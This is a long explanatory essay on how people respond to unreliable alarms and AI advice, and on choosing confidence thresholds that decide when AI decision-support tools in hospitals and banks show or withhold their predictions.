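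In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was real. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were right at least 70% of the time responded to nearly all. The average response rates look like probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Among the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost all.

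In the 1,000-case example, the unsure advice is right 57.5% of the time. The closest match is the group whose alarms were right half the time. Most of its members used a mixed strategy and responded to 66% of alarms on average. If people treat AI advice the same way, showing them the 400 unsure answers would not lead them to a sensible rule for following or ignoring the answers, and each person would settle on a different habit.

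People can also fail to ignore a worthless signal. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, but even at the end of the experiment they were still responding to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display participants were already reading. This is an argument for hiding bad advice rather than trusting people to learn to ignore it, especially if the advice appears in the middle of a patient's record or a loan application.

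Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions about alarms that people cannot check. If an alarm is right more than half the time, designers might as well automate the response, since people will respond to nearly every alarm anyway. If most of its alarms are false but missing a real danger would be disastrous, operators need a binding order to respond every time. Airlines give pilots such an order for the cockpit system that warns of a collision with another aircraft.

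### When people can check

In the second of these experiments, participants could check the container behind any alarm or green light, though each check took about eight seconds away from their other task. Being able to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Participants whose alarms were right only 10% of the time checked nearly all of them, and no one ignored 90% of their alarms.

Participants whose alarms were right 90% of the time made the right decision only 87% of the time, because they often trusted the alarm without checking. Participants with a less reliable alarm made the right decision after an alarm 98% of the time, because they didn't believe it.

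This checking took time. The groups whose alarms were right at most half the time averaged about 61 completed orders, compared with 75 for the same groups in the first experiment. The researchers then made a check take about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. Adding a third task had a stronger effect. Three of the 12 participants with the least reliable alarm ignored more than nine in ten alarms, and people whose alarms were right 70% of the time followed most of them without checking.

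People also tolerated the risk of reacting for nothing more than the risk of missing a fault. When an alarm was 90% likely to be real, many accepted a 10% risk of reacting for nothing, but when it was 90% likely to be false, they checked rather than accept a 10% risk of missing a fault. Both mistakes carried the same financial penalty, so participants brought this preference with them, perhaps encouraged by the story about a chemical plant.

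Checking may also explain why one field study found no cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 conflict alerts at five American control centres. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a real one or respond late, and aircraft there came too close no more often than elsewhere. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

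These controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so an alert adds to what they already know. They are also trained professionals with a great deal at stake, unlike students placing orders in an imaginary chemical plant. The study shows that a high rate of false alerts need not produce the effect seen in the laboratory. It does not prove that false alerts are harmless, because it compared only five centres, which may also differ in traffic and working habits.

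Driving research is similarly mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warning sounds once these included false alarms, whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. In some earlier simulator studies, drivers responded less to less reliable systems, while in others they responded about the same at different rates of false alarms.

Whether weak advice does harm by teaching people to ignore a tool therefore depends on whether they can check the advice and have time to do so. A loan officer with the full application and ten minutes to spare resembles the participants in the second experiment, while a doctor with a crowded waiting room is closer to those in the fourth. So a threshold that works in one workplace could fail in another.

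### Acting on the alarm and relaxing in the silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is holding back from action, or attending to something else, while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. They asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. Eight students had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. For another eight, the alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. For the last eight, the alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two faulty alarms were wrong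 equally often, and the researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | How well people detected failures (d′) | Seconds to report a failure | Seconds when a correct alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 | No alarm |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The measure d′ describes how well a person separates failures from normal readings. Zero means guessing, and higher is better. Students whose alarm gave many false alarms were less accurate and slower than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed many failures did about as well as those with no alarm. When their alarm did sound, they responded as fast as people with a perfect one, so the misses did not reduce compliance.

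False alarms, by contrast, damaged reliance as well as compliance. The alarm with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. They watched the gauge anyway, and their joystick work suffered. Tracking error averaged 243 in this group, compared with 182 in the group with many misses and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.

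A later experiment found the same asymmetry with less extreme alarms. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green light. In two groups, the green light was right 90% of the time. The group whose red light was right 95% of the time gave the green light weight, but the group whose red light was right 75% of the time gave it none. How often the green light was right did not affect how students treated the red one.

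One explanation for the asymmetry is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. After a false alarm, the operator sees at once that nothing is wrong, whereas a missed failure may go undetected. But the asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues gave feedback after every trial, which made both kinds of mistake equally visible. Perhaps people fear misses more than false alarms, and therefore stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as anything lowers their trust in the system.

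Manzey and colleagues did not find this spillover. In their first experiment, participants relied almost completely on a green light that was right at least 86% of the time, even when nine in ten of their alarms were false. They reacted quickly to misses, however. Participants who could check the green light almost never did when it was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of green lights when it was right 93% of the time. With a third task to do as well, they checked only about 9%.

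The experiments by Dixon and Wiczorek suggest that showing people bad AI advice could make them discount good advice from the same tool, which would be a reason to hide the bad advice. The contrary result makes this uncertain. All the alarms in these experiments also looked alike, so participants could not attribute the mistakes to a less reliable kind of alarm. Someone who sees confidence scores of 55% and 95% can distrust the low-scoring advice and still trust the high-scoring advice.

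Users complain about wrong advice, as programmers complained to GitHub about too many suggestions, but nobody sees the correct advice that a threshold has hidden. A designer who sets the threshold by listening to complaints will therefore tend to hide too much.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff sometimes fail to respond to alarms because there are too many of them. This is called alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue when the signals appear on a computer screen. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, studies have found that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Staff may respond slowly, silence the alarms or switch them off.

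The words "clinically insignificant" distinguish alert fatigue from the cry-wolf effect. A warning can be accurate and still waste time, for example by telling a doctor about a risk she has already weighed. Raising a confidence threshold removes warnings that are probably wrong but doesn't address accurate ones that nobody needs. It may even increase their share, since a model is often most confident about what is obvious to everyone.

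Radiologists in the German breast-screening study accepted nearly half of the AI's "safety net" warnings, much more than alert fatigue would suggest. Only about 9% had led to a cancer diagnosis by the time the results were published. The warnings were rare and arrived while the image was still open, so radiologists could check one by looking again at a marked area.

A mark on an image also affects how people treat the rest of it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested software that marks suspicious areas. People missed far fewer masses when these lay inside a marked area. But wrong marks led to more false alarms than no marks, and the study concludes that people relied too heavily on the marks. Reliance in Meyer's sense would also mean looking less carefully at the unmarked area.

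The simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used what is known about alerts to study which ones to hide. Its data came from emergency departments in Boston and Nashville. One model predicted at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, who would need intensive care or die. Another predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. An additional model, the "auditor", was meant to identify unreliable predictions so that the system could hide them.

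The simulated clinicians followed two rules based on research into hospital alerts. Under the first, they always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had arrived with a severe complaint, and they accepted one in five predictions for everyone else. Under the second, they changed their minds only when the model rated the patient as worse off than they had. Clinicians are often reluctant to dismiss a warning, partly for legal reasons.

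The results are clearest in the Nashville data. Each arrangement was scored on how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Discharge | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |

Across three versions of the auditor, hiding predictions at discharge returned clinicians to the score they got working alone, or slightly above it. At triage, it removed at least half of the small gain from showing every prediction. So an alert system that hides its weaker warnings can lose the benefit that justified installing it.

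The second rule, that clinicians never act on reassurance, is probably too strict. If it held, hiding an uncertain "this patient is fine" would change nothing, and only the hidden warnings would matter. But in the experiment on acute respiratory failure, clinicians who saw mostly wrong scores left more conditions untreated than clinicians with no AI, so reassurance does sway them. The simulation also leaves out alert fatigue, because it assumes that people respond to a given alert in the same way however many others they see.

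A higher acceptance rate after a tool cuts back its alerts doesn't by itself show that people pay more attention to the ones that remain. Suppose programmers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, and the tool learns to drop 20 that they would have rejected. They now accept 30 of 80, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. GitHub's higher acceptance rate after showing fewer suggestions may be partly or wholly this effect. To show that people take the remaining signals more seriously, a study must compare responses to the same signals with and without the cutback, as Noti and Chen's study nearly did with its random condition.

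### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A designer can use both thresholds instead of choosing between 590 alarms and 179. The software in the example would show a red alarm for patients above the higher threshold and an amber one for patients between the two.

| | Patients | About to become ill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| Amber alarm | 411 | 15 | 4% |
| No alarm | 9,410 | 5 | 0.05% |

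If a check takes three minutes, staff find one ill patient for every 7 minutes spent on red alarms and one for every 82 minutes spent on amber ones. They can respond to red at once and to amber when they have time. If the system used only the lower threshold, every alarm would look the same, and staff would not know which patients to check first. With only the higher threshold, they would get no alarm for the 15 patients in the amber group.

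Robert Sorkin and two colleagues described such graded alarms in 1988 as likelihood alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which likelihood alarms significantly improved people's decisions when no other source of information was available. But if people can look up the truth, they may check both kinds of alarm anyway, and the grade then mainly helps them decide what to check first. That is still useful to busy staff, who are the most likely to ignore an alarm.

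Graded alarms are similar to the three-signal advice that fact-checkers used as successfully as exact scores, and they have the same limits. Many alarms already use colour to show urgency, such as those in Bliss and colleagues' experiment, which went from green to yellow to red as urgency rose. A nurse used to that code may take amber to mean a minor illness when the designer meant an unlikely but serious one. The label should state the likelihood, for instance "about 1 in 25 patients with this alarm becomes ill".

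### Silence from an alarm and silence from an adviser

The alarm studies support withholding weak advice in one respect, because people respond more often and faster to signals that are usually right. A tool that shows only its better advice should therefore get more attention for it. The comparison is weaker in other respects, starting with how much a bad signal disrupts people. An alarm interrupts someone who is doing something else, while advice usually arrives on a case the person has to decide anyway. Hiding a weak recommendation may therefore save only a few seconds of reading, whereas hiding a weak alarm saves someone a trip to check it.

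People also get feedback on alarms that they rarely get on advice. A nurse who answers a false alarm sees that the patient is fine, but a loan officer who follows bad advice to reject an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. In the laboratory studies by Dixon, Manzey and Wiczorek, participants got feedback on their decisions, at least during practice, so they could judge how reliable the signals were. Without feedback, people may keep trusting unreliable advice long after they would have stopped trusting an equally unreliable alarm.

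The most serious difference is what silence means. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm "as a true reflection of the state of the world". With an alarm, this is usually sensible. In the example, a patient without an alarm has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of becoming ill. People who work with alarms for years learn to treat silence as a good sign.

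Silence means something different when a tool withholds advice. As in the heart-failure example, it can mark patients at above-average risk. If the software advised on every patient except the amber group, those with no advice would be about 70 times as likely to become ill as those it called "unlikely".

Some software avoids this problem because it gives an alert only when it finds danger and never reports that a patient is well. Hiding its uncertain warnings is the same as raising its threshold. The amber patients join those with no alert, making a group of 9,821, of whom 20, or about 1 in 490, become ill. Silence is still reassuring, though less so than before, and people can go on treating it as they always have. The 15 patients whose alarms have disappeared are worse off.

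Problems arise when staff do not know which of the two designs they are using, or when a hospital has both. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes two ways this could go wrong, though it did not study how clinicians would interpret a missing alert. People might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or they might learn that the system suppresses poor predictions and so trust whatever it does show. If the patient population then changes and nobody updates the auditor, wrong predictions will reach people who have stopped questioning them.

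A display can distinguish the two kinds of silence by labeling each one. In the example, the software could label the 9,410 patients "checked, low risk" and the 411 "checked, no reliable answer". The second label would appear for about 4% of patients, which is rare enough for staff to notice.

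## Whether a confidence score can tell which advice to hide

Software can label a patient "checked, no reliable answer" only if it can identify its own unreliable answers, and usually it has only a confidence score to do this with. The score should rank right answers above wrong ones and be calibrated near the threshold. For example, if a bank sets a 90% cutoff, answers that just reach it should be right about 90% of the time.

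### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often measure ranking with AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows two models that each answer 1,000 cases and get 800 right. Model A is the AI from the 1,000-case example, which gives one score to its confident answers and another to its unsure ones.

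| | Higher score | Right at that score | Lower score | Right at that score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 570 of 600 | 57.5% | 230 of 400 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 82% | 410 of 500 | 78% | 390 of 500 | 0.53 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Hiding advice below 80% confidence removes 170 of model A's 200 mistakes, along with 230 right answers. For model B, it removes 110 mistakes and 390 right answers, and 18% of the remaining advice is still wrong.

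Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. An ideal model that is right on 80% of cases could answer up to 80% of them without a mistake. By that standard, model A falls 5 points short at 60% coverage, and model B falls 18 points short at 50%. Besides poor ranking, such shortfalls can come from cases that nobody could predict, a model too simple for the task, too little test data, and new data that differ from the training data.

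Developers can correct calibration after training by replacing each score with the accuracy they measured at that score. Suppose model A had reported 99% and 80% instead of 95% and 57.5%. Correcting those scores would stop the bank from overestimating the advice's accuracy, but the same 400 answers would still rank last. Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves selective accuracy unchanged at every level of coverage.

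They also tested this on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. It made the networks much better calibrated but hardly brought them closer to the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed which answers ranked last. A hospital told that a product is "well calibrated" therefore still needs to ask how accurate the product's answers are above and below the proposed threshold.

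### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold lets through every mistake that has a high score. In the knee-scan estimate, these mistakes accounted for more than half of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician.

Withholding uncertain predictions can even leave a worse set than showing them all. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that use records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The main model's AUROC, which measures how well it separates patients with a condition from those without it, was 0.739. When the researchers withheld its most uncertain predictions at a range of thresholds, the AUROC for the rest averaged 0.705. The models were often unsure of correct predictions and confident in wrong ones, especially for conditions that were rare in the data.

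Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. A model confidently reports "absent" for 930 patients, 30 of whom have the condition, and is unsure about the other 70. If the tool hides its answers for those 70, the answers it still shows are 97% accurate, but all 30 of the answers shown for patients with the condition are wrong.

The usual summary of calibration did not reveal the problem, because the main model's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. Lechuga López and colleagues then trained a version that gave more weight to the rare conditions. Its average calibration error rose to nearly 5 points, yet withholding now raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.764, which the researchers consider a modest improvement. Results still varied a great deal between conditions.

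### Cases unlike the training data

Models are often confident about kinds of cases they have never met. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on a standard set of photographs with artificial defects of varying severity, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The more the images differed from the training data, the further selective accuracy fell below the ideal.

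In these conditions, a confidence threshold gives the least protection in the cases where people most expect it to help. A clinician who has learned that the tool withholds advice when its confidence is low may take advice on an unusual patient as a sign that the patient is ordinary.

Moving the threshold, as the sites that tried Google's mammography AI needed to do, can restore the intended share of cases with advice, but it won't separate mistakes from right answers if the model now scores both equally highly. To find out whether the model does this, someone has to check its advice against known outcomes from the new setting.

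### Gaps between groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while doing little for the people for whom the model is least accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets where a model could learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss fluid in patients without one, who may be undiagnosed.

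Raising the confidence threshold increased average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or became less accurate. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the share of cases the model answered from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

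Hiding low-confidence advice can lower the accuracy of the advice that remains when the model is wrong about a group more often than it is right. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 cases right in a small group. If 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones have high scores, hiding the other 60 answers cuts accuracy from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues prove that if the scores follow a certain symmetrical pattern, withholding more advice steadily raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily lowers it for one that starts below.

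They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and developers often don't have that information.

A group can also lose by getting less advice. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, gave three image models pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. They used the gap between a model's top two labels as the confidence score and set a single threshold meant to give answers on 80% of pictures. The group with the fewest answers had an answer rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. A background that did not match the bird could narrow the gap between the top two labels.

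Using only the strength of the best label as the score reduced the difference in coverage to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate by about 2 points. On another set of pictures, showing 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the error rate by about 4 points overall and by 5 to 7 points in the worst setting. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no score is best everywhere. They recommend comparing any fairer-looking score with one that just adds random noise, because noise also evens out who gets advice but makes the threshold less useful.

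Withholding more predictions for one group than another is not always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts how pupils will do on mathematics questions. Models set to withhold 20% of predictions withheld 19% to 22% for each gender, but 22% to 29% for older pupils and 15% to 18% for younger ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

When advice is withheld, the effect on the people concerned depends on who decides instead. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine a hypothetical lender whose model is less certain about groups with little credit history. Withholding uncertain predictions sends more applicants from these groups to loan officers working alone, so the applicants wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The researchers argue that a threshold that looks neutral could therefore be unlawful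 under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They consider a yellow warning flag beside uncertain advice easier to defend, because the officer still sees the prediction, but accept that nobody knows whether flags lead to better decisions.

If loan officers judge applicants better than the model does when its confidence is low, hiding its advice in those cases could help them. A bank can check by comparing the officers' accuracy with the model's for each group of applicants, though it will have no repayment records for people it refused.

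### A second model that predicts mistakes

If a model's confidence score is a poor guide to its mistakes, developers can train another model to predict them. The Peking University team's rule for knee scans similarly used the difficulty of the scan and the clinician's training as well as the AI's output. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, by Katherine Brown and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, tested three "auditors" on the emergency records from Boston and Nashville.

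The records covered about 454,000 patients at triage and 422,000 at discharge. The main model used details such as age, vital signs and earlier visits. The first of three auditors used the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty and the clinician's decision to estimate whether the prediction was wrong. The second used decision trees to predict mistakes, and the third used the same kind of trees to predict high uncertainty. The first auditor needs the clinician's decision, so it can work only if the clinician decides first, as in Noti and Chen's experiment.

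The researchers took the clinicians' decisions from the records and simulated how those clinicians would respond to the AI. Changing the assumed one-in-five acceptance rate for lower-risk patients made little difference to the findings.

The researchers also built an almost perfect model by looking up the right answer for each patient and giving it 95% of the time. The table shows each arrangement's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk.

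| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, triage | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Boston, discharge | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |
| Nashville, triage, 95% model | 0.772 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.772 to 0.842 |
| Nashville, discharge, 95% model | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.906 to 0.926 |

At discharge in Boston, clinicians ranked patients better than the ordinary model did. Seeing all the predictions made them less accurate, and hiding some recovered most of that loss, but they would still have done better without the tool. In the other three rows, the model did better than the clinicians, and showing every prediction worked better than hiding some.

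The 95% model made its mistakes at random, so no auditor could have predicted them, yet the auditors hid useful predictions. With one auditor, the triage result was the same as for clinicians alone, which suggests that this auditor hid nearly every prediction that could have changed a decision. The auditors were trained on the main model's predictions for that model's own training data, where models usually make fewer mistakes than on new patients.

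The team measured fairness by comparing, across groups defined by race, age and sex, how often each arrangement correctly flagged patients who had a bad outcome and how often it wrongly flagged others. With the ordinary model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. When the model was better than the clinicians, at least one auditor improved on clinicians alone without making decisions less fair. When the clinicians were better, no auditor made decisions fairer than the clinicians' own. The auditor that hid uncertain predictions was the fairest of the three in four of eight tests, but its lead was clear in only two.

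These results are more encouraging than those of Jones and colleagues, but Jones and colleagues assessed the model's own answers, while Brown's team assessed final decisions, which were mostly the clinicians'. The measure Brown's team used also would not show whether predictions were hidden more often for one group. No clinician took part in their study, and they recommend a trial that compares full advice, partly hidden advice and no advice.

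### Scores from language models

An auditor needs many past cases with known answers. For a general-purpose language model, developers often have none for the question at hand, so they have to get a confidence score from the model itself.

| Source of the score | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text (tokens) in its answer | Needs access that many companies do not offer |
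| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match | Costs several runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | The number is often too high |

In small models, stated confidence is usually the weakest of these scores. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. A score from the first token of the answer ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave its highest confidence on 97.7% of questions but got only 57% right, so a threshold on its stated confidence could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

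Every signal may be weak on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 difficult science questions put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement was most closely related to correctness, while stated confidence gave fewer errors for the same coverage. These differences could be due to chance because there were so few questions, and the study found no signal reliable enough to use by itself.

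Some larger models can state useful probabilities. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Opus's stated probabilities covered the whole scale, and the higher they were, the more often it was right. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, so thresholds of 40% and 70% would hide almost the same answers.

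Even a recent model can be confident when no right answer is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to match legal texts with court rulings, and in some questions none of the listed rulings was correct. On those, the model still chose a ruling 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. A threshold of 90% removed many of these wrong choices, but a designer would have to test the model on questions with known answers to find that threshold. A designer who chose 80% because it seemed cautious would probably have kept most of them.

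Developers can train a model to give better confidence scores, but the scores remain less reliable on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training cut the average calibration error of one agreement-based score from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training data. On other questions, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still slightly higher than the 17.6 points on familiar questions before training.

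### Training and prompting a model to abstain

A language model can also decline to answer without any outside threshold. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to encourage this. The simplest is an instruction such as "Answer the question only if answerable". In multiple-choice questions, adding "None of the above" to the options also works.

Developers can instead take questions that the model got wrong, replace its answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. The model then declines more often, but it may also decline questions it used to answer correctly. Studies disagree about whether a model that learns to abstain in one subject will do so in others. In preference training, developers show the model pairs of responses and reward the better one. They can rank a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong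 answer. This can reduce needless refusals, although it may add to them if the examples favour caution.

These methods leave the designer less control than a score does. If a hospital's tool withholds advice too often, the hospital can lower a score threshold the same day, but changing behavior learned in training requires retraining the model. The designer also cannot assume that two models will abstain equally often. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness (2026)* tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on four sets of questions and allowed them to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, but the overall abstention rate ranged from 4% to 46%.

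## How to choose the threshold

Once a bank or hospital has a usable confidence score, the best threshold depends on what happens to a case when the AI gives no answer. So routing and withholding need different rules. Both rules start from an older one for machines that recognise printed characters.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a risk problem, with separate weights for errors, refusals to answer and correct readings. The rule now named after him comes from a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

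Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining to answer costs c. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is smaller than c, which means when

p > 1 − c

If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 80%. In a yes-or-no task, the model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate only near the threshold.

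The 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases declined at each threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 92% to 90% adds 100 answers. If the probabilities are exact, about nine of those answers are wrong. Adding up the mistakes from each such step gives the total without checking any answers.

In practice, a model's probabilities contain mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. The cost c can also be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the cost of the handover is hard to estimate.

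### The rule for routing

When a model declines a case and a person takes over, the average loss c comes from the person's time and the person's mistakes. Suppose a person is right on 90% of cases, their time counts as a loss of 2 per case, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100. Then c is 10 for mistakes plus 2 for time, or 12. If the model decides, the average loss is 100 × (1 − p), where p is its confidence. The two losses are equal when p is 88%, so the model should decide the cases where its confidence is higher than that.

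In general, the AI should decide when

p > a − (cost of a look / cost of an error)

where a is the person's unaided accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived this rule for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or works out the case alone. The same arithmetic applies when software makes the choice. With a person who never makes mistakes, the threshold in the example would be 98%, which is Chow's rule with c at 0.02.

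Raising the cost of a wrong decision from 100 to 10,000 would raise the threshold only from 88% to 89.98%. The threshold can never exceed the person's accuracy, because the person would make some of these mistakes too.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the confidence scores are calibrated and that the person is equally accurate on every case. The second assumption often fails. In the test by Xu and colleagues, people answered about half the questions correctly overall, so the rule would have sent them the questions where the AI was least sure. They did worse than the AI on those questions. The rule requires the person's accuracy on cases near the threshold, not their average accuracy.

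Bansal and colleagues also tried training models to improve the team's performance instead of the model's accuracy alone. If a person redoes the cases below the threshold, the model's mistakes there do not matter, so a less accurate model could in principle lead to better team decisions. The retrained models usually did better on a measure that uses the model's own probabilities, but when the researchers counted right and wrong decisions, the retrained models did worse than the ordinary ones on all four real datasets.

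### The rule for showing advice

With withholding, the person decides every case, so the AI's mistakes do harm only when they change the person's decision. The rule therefore depends on how people respond, which takes three measurements:

- G, the points of accuracy that people gain from seeing advice when it is right
- D, the points they lose from seeing advice when it is wrong
- s, the change in their unaided accuracy when an abstention message appears

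If the AI's confidence p is calibrated, showing the advice changes the person's accuracy by pG − (1 − p)D on average. Withholding it with a message changes accuracy by s. Showing is better when pG − (1 − p)D is greater than s, which means when

p > (D + s) / (G + D)

In the camera-picture experiment by Bondi and colleagues, seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If the abstention message had no effect, the threshold would be 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7), or 63%. But the message raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which increases the threshold to (8.7 + 3.5) / (5.1 + 8.7), or 88%.

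| | G | D | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message has no effect | 5.1 | 8.7 | 0 | 63% |
| Message helps, as in the experiment | 5.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Message hurts by the same amount (invented) | 5.1 | 8.7 | −3.5 | 38% |

A model choosing between two answers is always at least 50% confident in the one it picks, so a threshold of 38% means showing all its advice. A hospital might be in the last row if the clinicians who left more conditions untreated after seeing "the model defers to you" are typical. If s is larger than G, the threshold is above 100% and the tool should never advise.

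The designer can include time in the same formula. If the time spent reading the advice is as bad as losing one point of accuracy, the designer adds 1 to the top of the fraction. If the advice saves time, as it did for the knee scans, the designer subtracts instead.

### When the effects change with confidence

The rule assumes that G and D are the same at every confidence level. The camera experiment cannot test this assumption, because all 80 pictures came from the confidence band where the AI was least sure. Setting a threshold of 88% from its figures means applying them to much easier pictures.

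On easier pictures, people would probably be right more often without advice, so good advice would help less. If G fell to 2, D stayed at 8.7 and the message had no effect, the threshold would be 81%. If the message still added 3.5 points, the tool should never advise. But the message would probably add less than that, since looking harder helps little on a picture people already find easy.

A designer with enough data can avoid the assumption by measuring people's accuracy at each score, which gives the curve V(x) that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. With less data, a designer can at least estimate G and D separately for low, middle and high confidence.

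The estimates are also imprecise. Each of the four messages appeared on 3,960 pictures, half of which the AI had labelled correctly. If those answers are treated as independent, chance alone makes the 63% estimate uncertain by about 16 points in either direction. But showing or hiding advice near the break-even point makes little difference. With the camera figures, wrongly showing or hiding advice 16 points from the right threshold lowers accuracy on those cases by about 2 points, and by less on cases nearer the threshold.

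### Explanations as a separate choice

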